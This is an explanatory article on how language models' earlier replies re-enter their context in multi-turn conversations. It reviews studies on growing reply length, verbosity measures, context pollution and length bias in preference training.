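# Feedback loops in multi-turn conversations with language models: how a model's own replies compound verbosity and other habits

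## How does a model's reply become part of its next input?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude use one to reply to a user's messages. Before each reply, the model receives the whole conversation as input, including its own earlier replies. This creates a feedback loop, in which habits and errors from early replies, such as wordiness, bulleted layouts or arithmetic mistakes, can recur in later ones. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes conversation as a process in which a model's previous responses become context for its later behaviour. However, the study measured scores on tasks such as coding and arithmetic, not reply length. Much of the research on the loop has the same limitation, and direct measurements of wordiness are few.

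### One token at a time

A model's output becomes part of its input even within a single reply. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a probability for each token that could come next, given the text so far. Software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. Once "all" is added, the probability that "the" comes next is 0.77.

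A language model supplies P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁), the probability of token i given every token before it. Generation of this kind is autoregressive, meaning that each output token is added to the input for the next one. The formula makes no distinction between tokens a person typed and tokens the model produced. If a reply begins "Here are five reasons," the most likely continuation is a list of five, so the first four words largely determine the reply's length. The ordinary procedure only adds text, so it cannot delete that opening if five turns out to be too many.

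The context is all the text the model reads before it writes its next reply. It has to fit within a maximum size, called the context window. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state*, the input, the output and any reasoning the model writes before its answer all count towards that maximum.

### What the model receives

The model receives a conversation as a list of messages, each labeled with a role. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to the company's software library for running models, lists the common roles: "system" for instructions on how the model should act, which usually come first, "user" for the person's messages, and "assistant" for the model's replies. A turn is one message from either side, and a round is a user message and the reply to it.

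In a conversation of three rounds, the application calls the model three times, and the list grows with each call.

| Call | Messages in the list, in order |
|---|---|
| For reply 1 | system instructions, user message 1 |
| For reply 2 | system instructions, user message 1, assistant reply 1, user message 2 |
| For reply 3 | system instructions, user message 1, assistant reply 1, user message 2, assistant reply 2, user message 3 |

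The model keeps no record of the conversation beyond the text in its input. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the interface developers use to reach Claude is stateless, so they must send the full history with every request. In the guide's examples, a greeting uses 12 input tokens and the reply uses 6 output tokens. The next request, which repeats both and adds a short question, uses 30 input tokens. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, also stay the same during a conversation. Jurafsky and Martin explain that a prompt changes only the context and the activity in the network.

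OpenAI and Anthropic also offer to store the transcript on their own servers, so the developer does not have to send it again. OpenAI still bills every earlier token in the chain as input. Anthropic's version is in beta, and the stored transcript expires five minutes after the last request.

Before the model runs, software converts the list of messages into one long sequence of tokens, with special markers where each message begins and ends. The last marker usually opens the assistant's turn. Hugging Face warns that without it, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. The role labels are therefore part of the text that the model continues, and they don't prove who wrote each message. Anthropic, for example, lets developers write "assistant" messages that Claude never produced. This is useful for research because an experimenter can replace one earlier reply, keep everything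 else the same and see what the model writes next.

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, has a compact notation for this. Let uₜ be the user's message in round t and rₜ the reply. With the ordinary history, the context for reply t is

Cₜ = (u₁, r₁, u₂, r₂, …, rₜ₋₁, uₜ).

Without the model's replies, the context is (u₁, u₂, …, uₜ), which contains only the user's messages. The removed replies, r₁ to rₜ₋₁, are the self-generated history. Şenol's worked example is a stock-keeping dialogue in which the user reports a delivery of 40 crates to a warehouse and then asks how many crates the warehouse holds. The context for that last answer contains every figure the model gave earlier, and nothing marks the wrong ones. Şenol measured accuracy, but the notation also applies to length, because nothing in the context marks a padded reply as padded.

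The model's replies in the conversation history can also include more than the user sees. Anthropic tells developers to put each reply back into the message list unchanged, and a reply may contain "thinking" blocks and requests to use software tools along with the visible answer.

### From one reply to the next session

Across turns, a model's whole reply enters the context for its next one, along with whatever the user wrote in between. An earlier reply can therefore affect a later one by two routes. The model reads the earlier reply directly, and it also reads a user message that the earlier reply helped to shape. For example, someone who receives a page of options will probably ask about one of them. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on multi-turn conversation, includes the second route in its definition of an interactive task, in which the next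 input depends on what the model has just written. Experimenters often exclude this route on purpose. For *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li and colleagues replayed recorded user messages and edited only the assistant's side, so their results isolate the direct route and leave out how real users would have reacted to the changes.

Sending the full history is a convention, and an application could send less. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* that researchers and deployed systems often treat the full transcript as the default. The main exception is when a conversation nears the limit of the context window. Many coding tools then use compaction, which replaces the older part of the context with a summary. The model itself usually writes this summary, so its next input still includes its own text.

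The message list from an ordinary conversation doesn't carry over to the next one, so the loop needs a memory store to continue across sessions. A memory store is text that an agent saves outside the context and reads back later. An agent is a model that software allows to act in repeated steps, for instance by running code or editing files. Huang and colleagues mention a growing number of tools that save reusable material, such as bug fixes or project constraints, to external files. When a new session begins, or when a search finds a match, the software copies some of that text into the context. If the model wrote the note, it is again reading its own writing, perhaps weeks later and without the conversation that explained it. A bad note can remain in the store after the exchange that produced it has ended. This loop is slower than the others and more selective, since only what the agent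 saved can come back.

The loop through the context does not change the model's weights, unlike the loop in which developers train a later model on text that earlier models wrote.

### Length and verbosity

Verbosity is length beyond what the request needs. Length is easy to count in words, characters or tokens, but someone has to judge how much the request needs. A thousand words may be concise for a contract review, while forty are too many for naming the capital of France.

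In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) wrote in advance the shortest answer to each of 304 simple requests that is still correct, clear and sufficient. A reply scores max(0, L − B), where L is its length in characters and B is the length of the minimal answer. Asked for the largest planet in the solar system, GPT-3.5 Turbo replied "Jupiter" and scored zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 added true but unnecessary details, such as diameters and comparisons with the Earth. GPT-5.2's median excess was 49.5 characters on factual questions but 190 on messages with almost no content, such as a bare "help", where a short request for clarification would have been enough. Each request was sent with no conversation before it, so the scores indicate how wordy a conversation is likely to be at the start, but not whether replies get longer as it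 continues.

Nobody can write down the minimal answer to a request for an essay or advice, so researchers need another test for verbosity. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, call a reply verbose if fewer tokens could carry the same meaning. This definition is good but hard to apply, so in practice they chose questions with answers of at most three tokens, told the models to be as concise as possible, and counted every longer reply as verbose. By this measure, GPT-4 was verbose 50.4% of the time, though that figure is now dated. The measure also counts replies with faults other than padding. For a question about the size of a dataset, where the correct answer was 3029, they counted "It is very large" as verbose, although its main fault is vagueness.

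Verbosity can also be rated. *When LLMs Over-Answer* (2026) compares model answers with accepted answers to questions about hardware description languages, which engineers use to specify chips. It classes 69.1% of the model answers as verbose, against 5.8% of the accepted ones. For *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025), two annotators labelled the function of each stretch of text in 500 replies. They found that about 18% was irrelevant to the question and about another 5% was conversational filler. Ratings depend heavily on how the scale is worded. Raters using the 0-to-4 scale in *SAGE* (2025) are rightly asked to consider what the prompt requested, but they will sometimes be grading length, because they must give the top verbosity score whether the length comes from repetition or from "rich and insightful detail".

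One could also try to measure new information per token. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) calculates the share of a reply that overlaps with a reference text, and lowers the score when the reply is longer than the reference without a matching gain in content. *Dual-Density Inference for Efficient Language Model Reasoning* (2025) uses compression, and finds that the calculations in a model's reasoning are 4.3 times as dense as the explanatory language around them, though it measured reasoning traces and not replies to a user. Density scores can also mislead. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026) defined density as keywords per word, but the keyword count reached its maximum in all but the shortest replies. The score therefore just fell as length rose, with a rank correlation of about −1, and the paper rightly does not treat it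 as separate evidence.

The most useful measure for studying the loop is often the length of a reply relative to other replies to the same request. Replies in round 8 may be longer than those in round 2 just because the questions are harder. Comparing replies to the same question after different histories rules out that explanation.

### Carry-over, and an example

Carry-over occurs when a feature of an earlier reply, such as its length, layout, tone or a mistake, makes the same feature more likely in a later one. Researchers have reported that models copy their own replies in several ways. Huang and colleagues describe the spread of errors and stylistic leftovers, which they call context pollution, and *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) describes reduced exploration by agents. Carry-over that starts from one reply, such as a single over-long answer, can be called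 a precedent effect.

The following example and its word counts are invented. In turn 1, a user asks a nine-word question that could be answered in one word: what is the largest planet in the solar system? In turn 2, the model writes 90 words, with a heading, four bullet points and a closing sentence. In turn 3, the user asks in six words how many moons Mars has. The context, excluding the system instructions, is now 105 words long, and the model wrote 86% of them. In turn 4, the model writes 80 words, with a heading, a bullet point for each of the two moons and a closing sentence. If the user then asks which planet is closest to the Sun, the context already contains two examples of a short question followed by a long answer. If the model had answered both earlier questions in one word, its own text would make up about 8% of the context at that point.

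The example alone doesn't show carry-over, because a model that tends to use bullet points might have written the same 80 words about Mars whatever came before. One could test this by replacing the long answer in turn 2 with "Jupiter" and asking about Mars again many times, since the choice of tokens is partly random. If the new replies average 60 words, then one of the original 80 words was needed, 59 came from the model's usual wordiness, and 20 came from the effect of the earlier long answer.

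## Do replies get longer as a conversation goes on?

Replies get longer in some conversations and shorter in others. In experiments, they grew when a model revised one piece of work over several rounds and when it talked to someone who was becoming upset. In another experiment, which used short questions about pictures, answers shrank. In records of ordinary use, a reply's position in the conversation makes little difference to its length. These studies measured different things, from characters of program code to new information per token, so their numbers are not directly comparable.

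### Answers that grow with each attempt

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) tested what happens when a user reveals an instruction piece by piece. The study split each of 600 instructions from existing tests, covering six tasks, into short pieces. One instruction asks how long Jay will need to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and gives the hourly rate, the target and the melting later. A language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. The fifteen models tested also received each instruction in its original form and as a bulleted list of all the pieces.

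The main result is that task scores were 39% lower on average when the instruction arrived in pieces. For four of the tasks, Laban and Hayashi also measured the length of the answer itself, such as a Python function or a database query, without any explanation around it. In three of these tasks, the first attempt was about as long as the answer to the full instruction in a single turn, although the model had seen only part of the request. Later attempts got longer, and the last ones were 20% to 300% longer than the single-turn answers. Laban and Hayashi call this answer bloat.

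Some growth is reasonable, since a function with five requirements usually needs more code than a function with two. But by the end of the conversation the model has received at most the same requirements as in the single-turn version, so the requirements don't explain the extra length. Even correct Python programs averaged 850 characters when the instruction came in pieces, 27% more than the 668 they averaged when it came whole. Correct database queries averaged 129 characters when the instruction came in pieces and 113 when it came whole. Since the shorter programs also passed the tests, much of the extra length is verbosity.

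The rise from one attempt to the next is less certain. The simulation stopped as soon as the model gave a correct answer, so late attempts come mostly from tasks that the model found hard, and those may need longer answers anyway. This problem affects the correct programs less. If anything, the tasks that models still solved when they received them in pieces were probably the easier ones, which would make their programs shorter.

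The summary task directly tests verbosity because it had a 300-word limit. Models mostly kept to the limit when they received everything at once, but often exceeded it when the documents arrived two at a time. Laban and Hayashi describe this as forgetting the instruction, but copying an earlier long summary would produce the same result.

They also compared the length of whole replies with task scores. For each pair of model and instruction, they sorted ten conversations by the average length of the model's replies. On five of the six tasks, the fifth with the shortest replies scored 10% to 50% higher than the fifth with the longest.

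| Task | Score with the shortest replies | Score with the longest replies |
|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 55.3 | 42.5 |
| Arithmetic problems | 62.9 | 56.1 |
| Database queries | 43.8 | 31.3 |
| Commands to software tools | 41.5 | 50.8 |
| Captions for tables | 25.0 | 21.8 |
| Summaries of documents | 15.4 | 10.3 |

Each conversation is compared only with others that had the same model and instruction, so differences between models or instructions cannot explain these gaps. But the gaps don't show that long replies cause bad answers. A conversation that succeeds early ends before the longer late attempts, so success may shorten the average reply. Long replies can also be a sign of answering too soon, since a complete program is longer than a clarifying question. On the Python and arithmetic tasks, conversations scored 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the opening fifth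 and 64.4 when its first attempt came in the last fifth. Laban and Hayashi trimmed summaries longer than 300 words before scoring them, which may have lowered the scores of the longest ones.

The paper's explanation is that longer replies contain more guesses, which the model later confuses with what the user said. This is plausible, and it would make an overly long reply harmful even if later replies stayed the same length.

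### Longer replies to an upset user

*EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the length of whole replies in each round of a conversation. The benchmark tests whether a model can calm or win over a person. A language model plays that person, for example a customer who demands a refund after the deadline. Zhu and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 213 scenarios of up to eight rounds. Its replies averaged 78 characters in the first round and 161 in the eighth, and the average rose every round.

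The replies doubled in length, but 161 characters is still short, and an angry customer may need a fuller answer than a calm one, so this is evidence about length more than verbosity. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model writes more as the user becomes more difficult or emotional. The benchmark scores fit this explanation. A score of zero means the user's state did not change over the conversation, and Qwen3-8B averaged −22.4, so its users usually ended up worse off.

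Reply length followed a different pattern after reinforcement learning, in which the model practised these conversations and was rewarded for improving the user's state. At a late stage of training, replies grew from 103 characters in the first round to 122 in the third, then shrank to 109 by the eighth. The reward did not depend on length. But the average score also rose, to +22.4 by the end of training, so the trained model was usually answering a calmer user in the later rounds. The shorter late replies could mean that the model had lost a habit of escalating, or just that it had fewer problems to respond to.

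Repetition can also increase without any measured growth in length. In one of the refund conversations, the untrained model restated its 14-day rule in almost the same words each time, and the customer became angrier. *EmoHarbor* (2026) found a similar pattern in simulated emotional-support conversations of up to 15 turns, where the model Doubao-Pro's ratings for redundancy got markedly worse as the conversations went on. The paper attributes this to repetitive or formulaic replies. Simulated users often left early when the support was poor, so the worse ratings in later turns probably come from conversations that were going relatively well.

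### Less new information in later replies

In *MTalk-Bench*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured content density instead of length, testing human speakers and ten models that listen and answer in speech over three rounds of dialogue. Every model's content density fell between the first round and the third, from 98.8 to 77.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o Realtime and from 92.2 to 69.0 for Alibaba's Qwen-Omni-Turbo. According to Du and colleagues, later replies contain more tokens but proportionally less new information.

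The paper interprets this as models struggling to use the earlier conversation in the second round, then recovering in the third by saying more. The quality scores only partly support this. Seven of the ten models scored higher in the third round than in the second, but GPT-4o Realtime, Step-Audio-Chat and Moshi scored lower.

The human speakers' density also fell, from 81.3 to 69.6, and five of the ten models had a smaller drop. People in a conversation refer back to what they have already said and confirm things before adding to them, so some loss of density is normal in these dialogues and not a fault of the models. Density can also fall without replies getting longer, if they repeat more.

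### Answers that get shorter

Teja, Khan and colleagues reported the opposite result in *Composition, Not Conversation* (September 2026). They wrote 300 questions about 93 images and put them to 13 models that read both images and text. In one group of conversations, the model saw the whole image but received the question in pieces. Its first attempt at an answer averaged 86 characters, and its tenth averaged 57. Answers also got shorter when the image arrived in pieces.

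When the model received the same question all at once, its average answer was 18 characters. The first attempt in the divided version was nearly five times as long, and the tenth was still about three times as long. Teja and colleagues conclude that a model pads its answer immediately when it has only part of the question, and they describe much of the padding as hedging. They may have contributed to the padding by telling the model that information could arrive over several messages and asking for either an answer or one clarifying question each time.

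Differences in the type of answer probably explain much of the disagreement with Laban and Hayashi. A program grows as the user adds requirements, and parts based on wrong guesses can stay in it. The answer to a question about a picture may be a single number or color, which doesn't get longer as the question becomes more precise. The model also has less to hedge about as the user supplies the missing details.

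The figure for the tenth attempt needs some caution. The questions came in three to six pieces, so ten attempts must have been uncommon, and the late averages probably come from a small and unusual set of conversations. Accuracy rose from 34% on the first attempt to 51% on the sixth, then fell to 26% on the tenth.

This study also reports how accuracy varied with reply length in newer commercial models, but not how their reply length changed from round to round. When information arrived over several messages, GPT-5.6-Luna was correct 69.7% of the time in the 20% of its conversations with the shortest replies and 57.5% in the 20% with the longest. For Gemini-3.7-Flash, the figures were 85.8% and 81.6%. The eleven open models averaged 49.3% and 41.0%. When everything arrived in one message, the open models did best with replies of medium length, so some of the extra words were probably useful.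 Teja and colleagues compared each model only with itself, but unlike Laban and Hayashi, they did not compare replies to the same question, so hard questions may have led to replies that were both longer and less accurate.

### Little change in ordinary use

In records of real conversations, replies show no strong trend toward getting longer or shorter. In *ThoughtTrace* (2026), the average reply length at each turn was between about 480 and 810 tokens, and it was near the bottom of that range by turn 20. Users' messages stayed about the same length. Because individual replies at every turn ranged from almost nothing to well over 2,000 tokens, *ThoughtTrace* advises against reading the small differences between turns as a trend.

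These averages make it unlikely that replies grow steadily in most conversations, but they do not rule out carry-over. Someone who writes 20 messages is probably asking for different things from someone who stops after two, and an average over all users can combine conversations in which replies grow with others in which they shrink. A model could also match the length of a long first reply for 20 rounds, and the average would stay level.

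### What could make replies grow

At least four things could lengthen later replies. The task may gain requirements, the user may become harder to satisfy, the model may be unsure what the user wants, or the model may copy its own earlier replies. Only the last of these is carry-over. The table shows which causes each experiment can rule out for its main result.

| Result | More requirements | Harder user | Unsure model | Copying itself |
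|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laban and Hayashi: final answers longer than single-turn answers | Yes | Mostly | Partly | No |
| Zhu and colleagues: replies double in length | No | No | No | No |
| Du and colleagues: information density falls | No | No | No | No |
| Teja and colleagues: first attempts longer than single-turn answers | Yes | Yes | No | Mostly |

Users add requirements as real conversations go on, so any study that compares early replies with late ones has to account for this. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) analysed users' messages in commercial conversations and in a dataset called PRISM. In the commercial data, 19.4% of follow-up messages added a new kind of detail to the request, compared with 21.2% in PRISM. In conversations with at least five user messages, the opening message rarely contained every kind of detail that came up. Laban and Hayashi, and Teja and colleagues,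 account for the added requirements by comparing their results with answers to the complete request. The length curve from Zhu and colleagues has no such comparison.

Zhu and colleagues found that replies grew longer, and the leading explanation is that the user became harder to deal with. But their experiment cannot separate this from the model copying its own earlier replies, because the user gets more upset as the model's text accumulates, and either could make replies longer. The simulated user in Laban and Hayashi's experiment only supplies information and does not lose patience, but the model may still respond to a further message as if its last answer was inadequate.

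Uncertainty about the request is a poor explanation for answer bloat. If it were the main cause, replies would be longest at the start, when the model has the least information, and would shrink as the user supplied more. Teja and colleagues found this pattern, but Laban and Hayashi found that answers were longest at the end, when the user had supplied the most information. The model may still be uncertain at that point about which of its earlier guesses to discard.

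Laban and Hayashi attribute answer bloat to the model's reliance on its previous attempts. A model may keep code that it wrote for a wrong guess and add code for the real requirement, so the program grows. Or it may treat the length of its last answer as a pattern to follow, which could lengthen a reply even on a new subject. The snowball and database conversations each stay on one problem, so they cannot separate these two explanations. None of these length studies replaced an earlier reply, so none isolates the effect of copying.

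Copying can explain very little of the padding in the first attempts in Teja and colleagues' study, because the model had written little or nothing before them. The replies then got shorter, so if models do copy the length of their earlier answers, something else outweighed that tendency in those conversations.

### Where the first long reply comes from

The first reply in a conversation has no earlier reply to copy, so its length depends on the request, the system instructions and the model's training. One likely source of excess length is preference training, in which people choose the better of two replies to the same request. Developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict those choices, then train the chat model to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

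A common formula for the reward model gives the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B as

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the two rewards. Suppose that two replies differ only in length and that raters choose the longer one 56.5% of the time. The rewards that fit those choices best differ by about 0.26 in favor of the longer reply. This advantage is small in any one comparison. But training adjusts the chat model over a great many replies, and writing more is an easy way to collect the extra reward on almost any request.

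Human judges in a study by Du and colleagues chose the longer of two spoken replies 56.5% of the time. They were evaluating finished models, not supplying training data, but the task was similar. Models acting as judges also preferred longer replies. Qwen-Omni-Turbo chose them 58.6% of the time, GPT-4o Realtime 57.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 52.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was therefore less biased towards length than the human judges, and GPT-4o Realtime was only slightly more biased, although Du and colleagues say that automated judges are more biased than people.

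Longer replies may sometimes be preferred because they are better. Du and colleagues found that extremely short answers performed poorly, and that once an answer was long enough to be clear, extra length often added redundancy. Scoring replies against a checklist does not remove the bias toward length. In *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a benchmark for spoken conversation, the number of listed criteria a model met rose roughly linearly with its average reply length. This compares different models, and the more capable ones may simply write more. Still, a longer reply has more chances to include something on the list, and a developer who selects models by such scores will tend to select wordy ones.

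These preferences can explain why a conversation starts with a long reply, but they don't by themselves explain why replies get longer, because a model with a fixed bias toward length would write too much in every round. They also don't account for a drawback of longer replies, which is that the model has to process them again every time it answers. A rater who compares two single replies doesn't see the rest of the conversation, where this happens.

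## Is the model's own earlier text the cause?

The model's own earlier text is at least part of the cause. Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier replies in real conversations with one-sentence summaries and left the users' messages unchanged. The median length of the models' next replies fell by roughly 25%. This is the most direct evidence so far that long replies in the history make later replies longer. But the earlier replies came from other models, and the figure covers only one step of the loop.

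### Why growth is not enough

Replies can get longer for reasons other than the model's earlier text, such as an angrier user, as in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues. Even if long replies follow other long replies, that does not prove a loop, because a user who wants detail in round 2 will probably want it in round 3 too.

The test is to run the same conversation with two different sets of past replies. If Cₜ is the ordinary context in round t and C′ₜ is the same context with altered replies, the effect of the alteration on length is

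E[Lₜ | C′ₜ] − E[Lₜ | Cₜ],

where Lₜ is the length of the new reply and E means the average over many runs. The user's messages stay the same, so they cannot explain a difference between the averages.

Averages matter because one run can mislead. Li and colleagues edited past replies and measured how task scores changed. They took 60 edits that had made a large difference and ran each twice more at temperature 0, which is meant to remove randomness. Only 43 of the 60 had the same kind of result (a better, worse or unchanged score) in all three runs.

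A drawback of the method is that some recorded messages no longer fit the altered replies. For example, "make it shorter" makes little sense after a one-sentence reply.

The choice of replacement for the model's earlier replies also matters. A blank placeholder removes the wordy style, but it also removes facts that the next question may depend on. A summary removes the style but keeps the main facts. Unrelated text of the same length preserves only the size of the context. Each of these changes more than verbosity, so an experiment with several replacements is more informative than one with a single replacement.

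### Five versions of the same conversation

For a paper released in February 2026, Huang and colleagues sampled 200 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs, and 150 from ShareLM, which pools logs from several sources. The WildChat users had talked to GPT-4 models, and the ShareLM users to versions of ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. Each conversation had five to ten rounds, and the topics included coding, mathematics, science, business, education and creative writing.

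Four other models then wrote new replies to the same user messages. Three were open models that write out their reasoning before they answer: Qwen3-4B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. The fourth was GPT-5.2, a much stronger commercial model from OpenAI. Each model answered with the full history and with four reduced versions of it.

For every message from round 2 onward, GPT-5 compared a reply written with the full history to one written with a reduced history, and chose a winner or declared a tie. It judged overall quality and staying on topic separately. The table shows what the model read before its third reply, and for how many of the four models the reduced history was comparable to the full one.

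| Version | Context for the third reply | Comparable on quality | Comparable on topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | u₁, r₁, u₂, r₂, u₃ | (baseline) | (baseline) |
| Summaries | u₁, summary of r₁, u₂, summary of r₂, u₃ | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Last exchange only | u₂, r₂, u₃ | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Placeholders | u₁, placeholder, u₂, placeholder, u₃ | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| No history | u₃ | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

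"Comparable" is a generous label here, because it includes cases where the reduced history lost, as long as the confidence intervals of the two win rates were no more than ten percentage points apart. Even so, summaries often beat the full history outright. The model being tested wrote these summaries itself, one sentence per reply.

The makeup of the conversations explains why models could do without so much of the history. GPT-5 classified 36.4% of the later user messages as new requests that made sense on their own. Another 30.5% were follow-ups with concrete feedback, such as a request to use Python instead of Java, and a model can often act on these using only the user's messages. The remaining 33.1% referred back without detail ("reflect on your response"), so a placeholder is a poor substitute for the earlier reply.

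The change in length is better evidence for a loop than the quality scores are. If models had ignored their old replies, new replies would have been equally long with and without them. The quality scores show that old replies are often unnecessary, but not that they cause anything.

### What summaries did to length

Huang and colleagues explain the 25% reduction by saying that models with the full history tend to rehash their earlier replies. In one of their two worked examples, a user asks about RMSProp, a method for adjusting the size of a neural network's learning steps. The user asks in round 2 why it helps to divide each step by a running estimate of the variance, and in round 3 whether this would slow down a network that is still far from the right answer.

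With the full history, the reply to the round 3 question was 11,153 characters and listed eight benefits of the method. Only the last two addressed the new question, and the rest mostly answered the round 2 question again. With summaries, the reply was 3,754 characters and made four points focused on the new question.

The other example is a programming conversation in which the first reply was 36,000 characters long. In round 4, the user asked for a small test function. With the full history, the model wrote 21,174 characters, reusing the old code and never producing the function. With summaries, it produced the function in a reply of 5,065 characters.

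In these examples, the replies with summaries are 66% and 76% shorter, a much larger reduction than is typical. This is expected because Huang and colleagues took the examples from cases where the judge preferred the summary version.

The 25% figure measures length, but it is also evidence about verbosity. Quality mostly held up or improved as the replies got shorter, so much of the missing text was probably unnecessary. The judge's instructions for the topic score penalize "unnecessary fillers", which favors short replies. The instructions for the quality score have no such rule and include completeness as a criterion, which should favor longer replies if anything.

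It is less clear which property of the old replies made the new ones long. A model with the full history has more old material to repeat, as in the RMSProp example. It also has several long replies to imitate, whereas a history of one-sentence summaries gives it short ones. The full history also makes the context longer, which could affect a model regardless of the content. Li and colleagues found that the size of the history alone could not explain its effect on task scores, but they did not test reply length.

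The single figure also covers four quite different models, with no breakdown. Huang and colleagues limited Qwen3-4B to 1,024 tokens per reply and GPT-OSS-20B to 2,048. These limits cut the longest replies most, so they may have hidden part of the effect in those two models.

The result also seems fairly new. In an abstract for ICLR 2026, Huang and colleagues describe three reduced contexts instead of four and do not mention summaries. They probably added the summaries in a later revision, so other researchers have had little time to repeat the comparison.

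### How often old replies spoil new ones

Huang and colleagues also counted cases of context pollution, in which errors and stylistic habits carry over from earlier replies. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, read 729 replies that GPT-5.2 wrote in 150 WildChat conversations. It flagged 104 replies (14.3%), and 59 conversations (39.3%) had at least one flagged reply.

The counts below are for GPT-5.2. The examples come from the paper's appendix and involve several models.

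| Type | Flagged replies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the new instruction | 39 | Asked to reflect on its coding tutorial, Qwen3 writes the tutorial again |
| Reusing wrong code | 30 | GPT-5.2 keeps invented import paths after the user has corrected the code |
| Repeating a false claim | 27 | Qwen3 lists *The Bell Jar* as a novel with a child narrator, then copies the list into an abstract |
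| Reasoning style or verbosity | 6 | Qwen3-4B's list of possible features grows from one reply to another |
| Misusing a formula | 1 | DeepSeek's model reuses its own formula and reverses the meaning |

The types add up to 103, one fewer than the reported total.

Only six of the 729 flagged replies, less than 1%, fell under style or verbosity. The method was likely to miss carried-over wordiness, so this low count is weak evidence that it is rare in GPT-5.2. The annotating model's instructions were to flag only what was "clearly harmful or incorrect" and to leave normal continuity alone, so a correct reply twice as long as necessary would usually pass. Each flagged reply also received only one type, so a long reply with an old bug in it would probably count as a code error.

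The category fit GPT-5.2 poorly because it covers verbose reasoning as well as style, and GPT-5.2 does not reveal its reasoning. Some of the missing cases may also have been counted under the type at the top of the table, where Huang and colleagues include replies that keep an earlier style against the user's wishes. They checked a subset of the flagged replies by hand, which can catch replies that were wrongly flagged but not those that were missed. The six cases are therefore weak evidence about how often wordiness carries over.

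### A list that grew

The clearest example of amplified style comes from Qwen3-4B. A user asks what software for storing recipes should include, and mentions a standard recipe format and visibility in search engines. In its reasoning before the answer, the model lists obvious parts such as ingredients and cooking time. It then adds about 30 items beginning with "Also", such as support for caching, unit conversions, voice assistants, and sharing by email.

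In round 3, the user asks a narrower question, about reviews and scores. With the full history in its context, the model repeats the same pattern, listing more than 50 "Also" items in its reasoning, including several ways to store the same rating. The reply that follows is about 800 words long and largely redundant. When placeholders replace its old replies, the model's reasoning has no such list. The model refers back to the user's request for only an outline and proposes three variables and four short functions, with some notes on search engines and flexibility. The judge gave the long version 3 out of 10 for quality and the short one 8.

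The list got longer even though the question got narrower, as we would expect if the model were copying and extending its own pattern. But Qwen3-4B wrote the first list with no earlier reply to copy, so it can write this way without an example from itself. One run with each history is too few to tell how often it would do so in round 3 without the first list.

The placeholder version also had system instructions that explained the placeholders and told the model to focus only on the user's most recent message. That last instruction alone could make a reply shorter. The summary version had no such instruction, so this problem doesn't affect the 25% figure.

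### The filler test

Long contexts can make models less accurate whatever the text is about, so some of the 104 flagged replies might have gone wrong because of the amount of history rather than its content. To test this, Huang and colleagues took the 96 flagged replies in the three most common types and replaced every earlier reply in those conversations with unrelated text of the same length. They used random Python code for code errors and Wikipedia passages for the other two types. GPT-5.2 then answered the same user message again, and the same annotating model examined the new reply.

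It flagged none of the 96. Huang and colleagues conclude that the content of past replies contributes more to context pollution than the length of the context does.

The conclusion is plausible, but the test is weaker than a score of 96 out of 96 suggests. Context pollution by definition comes from an earlier reply, and a random Wikipedia passage offers almost nothing to carry over, since it contains no false claim about the user's topic and no plan for the user's code. The annotating model is also told to compare each reply with the conversation so far. If that conversation now contained the filler, GPT-5.2 could have invented the same import paths again without being flagged, because no earlier reply contained them.

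Another problem is that Huang and colleagues regenerated only replies that had already gone wrong once. GPT-5.2's output is partly random, so some of those replies would have had no fault on a second attempt, even with the history unchanged. Huang and colleagues don't report running that test. Li and colleagues' results at temperature 0 suggest that the share of such replies could be considerable, and GPT-5.2 ran at its default settings.

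Chance alone is still a poor explanation for a count of zero. If the history made no difference and flags fell on replies at random, at the overall rate of 96 in 729, the annotating model would have flagged about 13 of the 96 new replies. If the replies are also independent, the probability of no flags is (1 − 96/729)⁹⁶, or about one in a million. Changing the history must have mattered, though partly because it left so little for the annotating model to find.

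The test also cannot show whether filler causes problems of its own, because it excluded the 625 replies that were clean the first time. Filler may well cause such problems. In one new reply, GPT-5.2 apologized because "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies" and called them garbage. The apology also shows that a model can treat text as its own just because it carries the assistant's label.

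The test provides no evidence about verbosity, because the six style cases were not among the 96. A better control would replace a padded reply with a concise one containing the same facts, so that any difference in the length of the next reply came from the padding.

### Other models' words, and a model as judge

Most of these results depend on a language model's judgment. One of the paper's authors checked 80 of GPT-5's decisions and agreed with 74 on quality and 75 on topic. The agreement is reassuring, but the sample is small, and an outside reader would have been a better check than an author.

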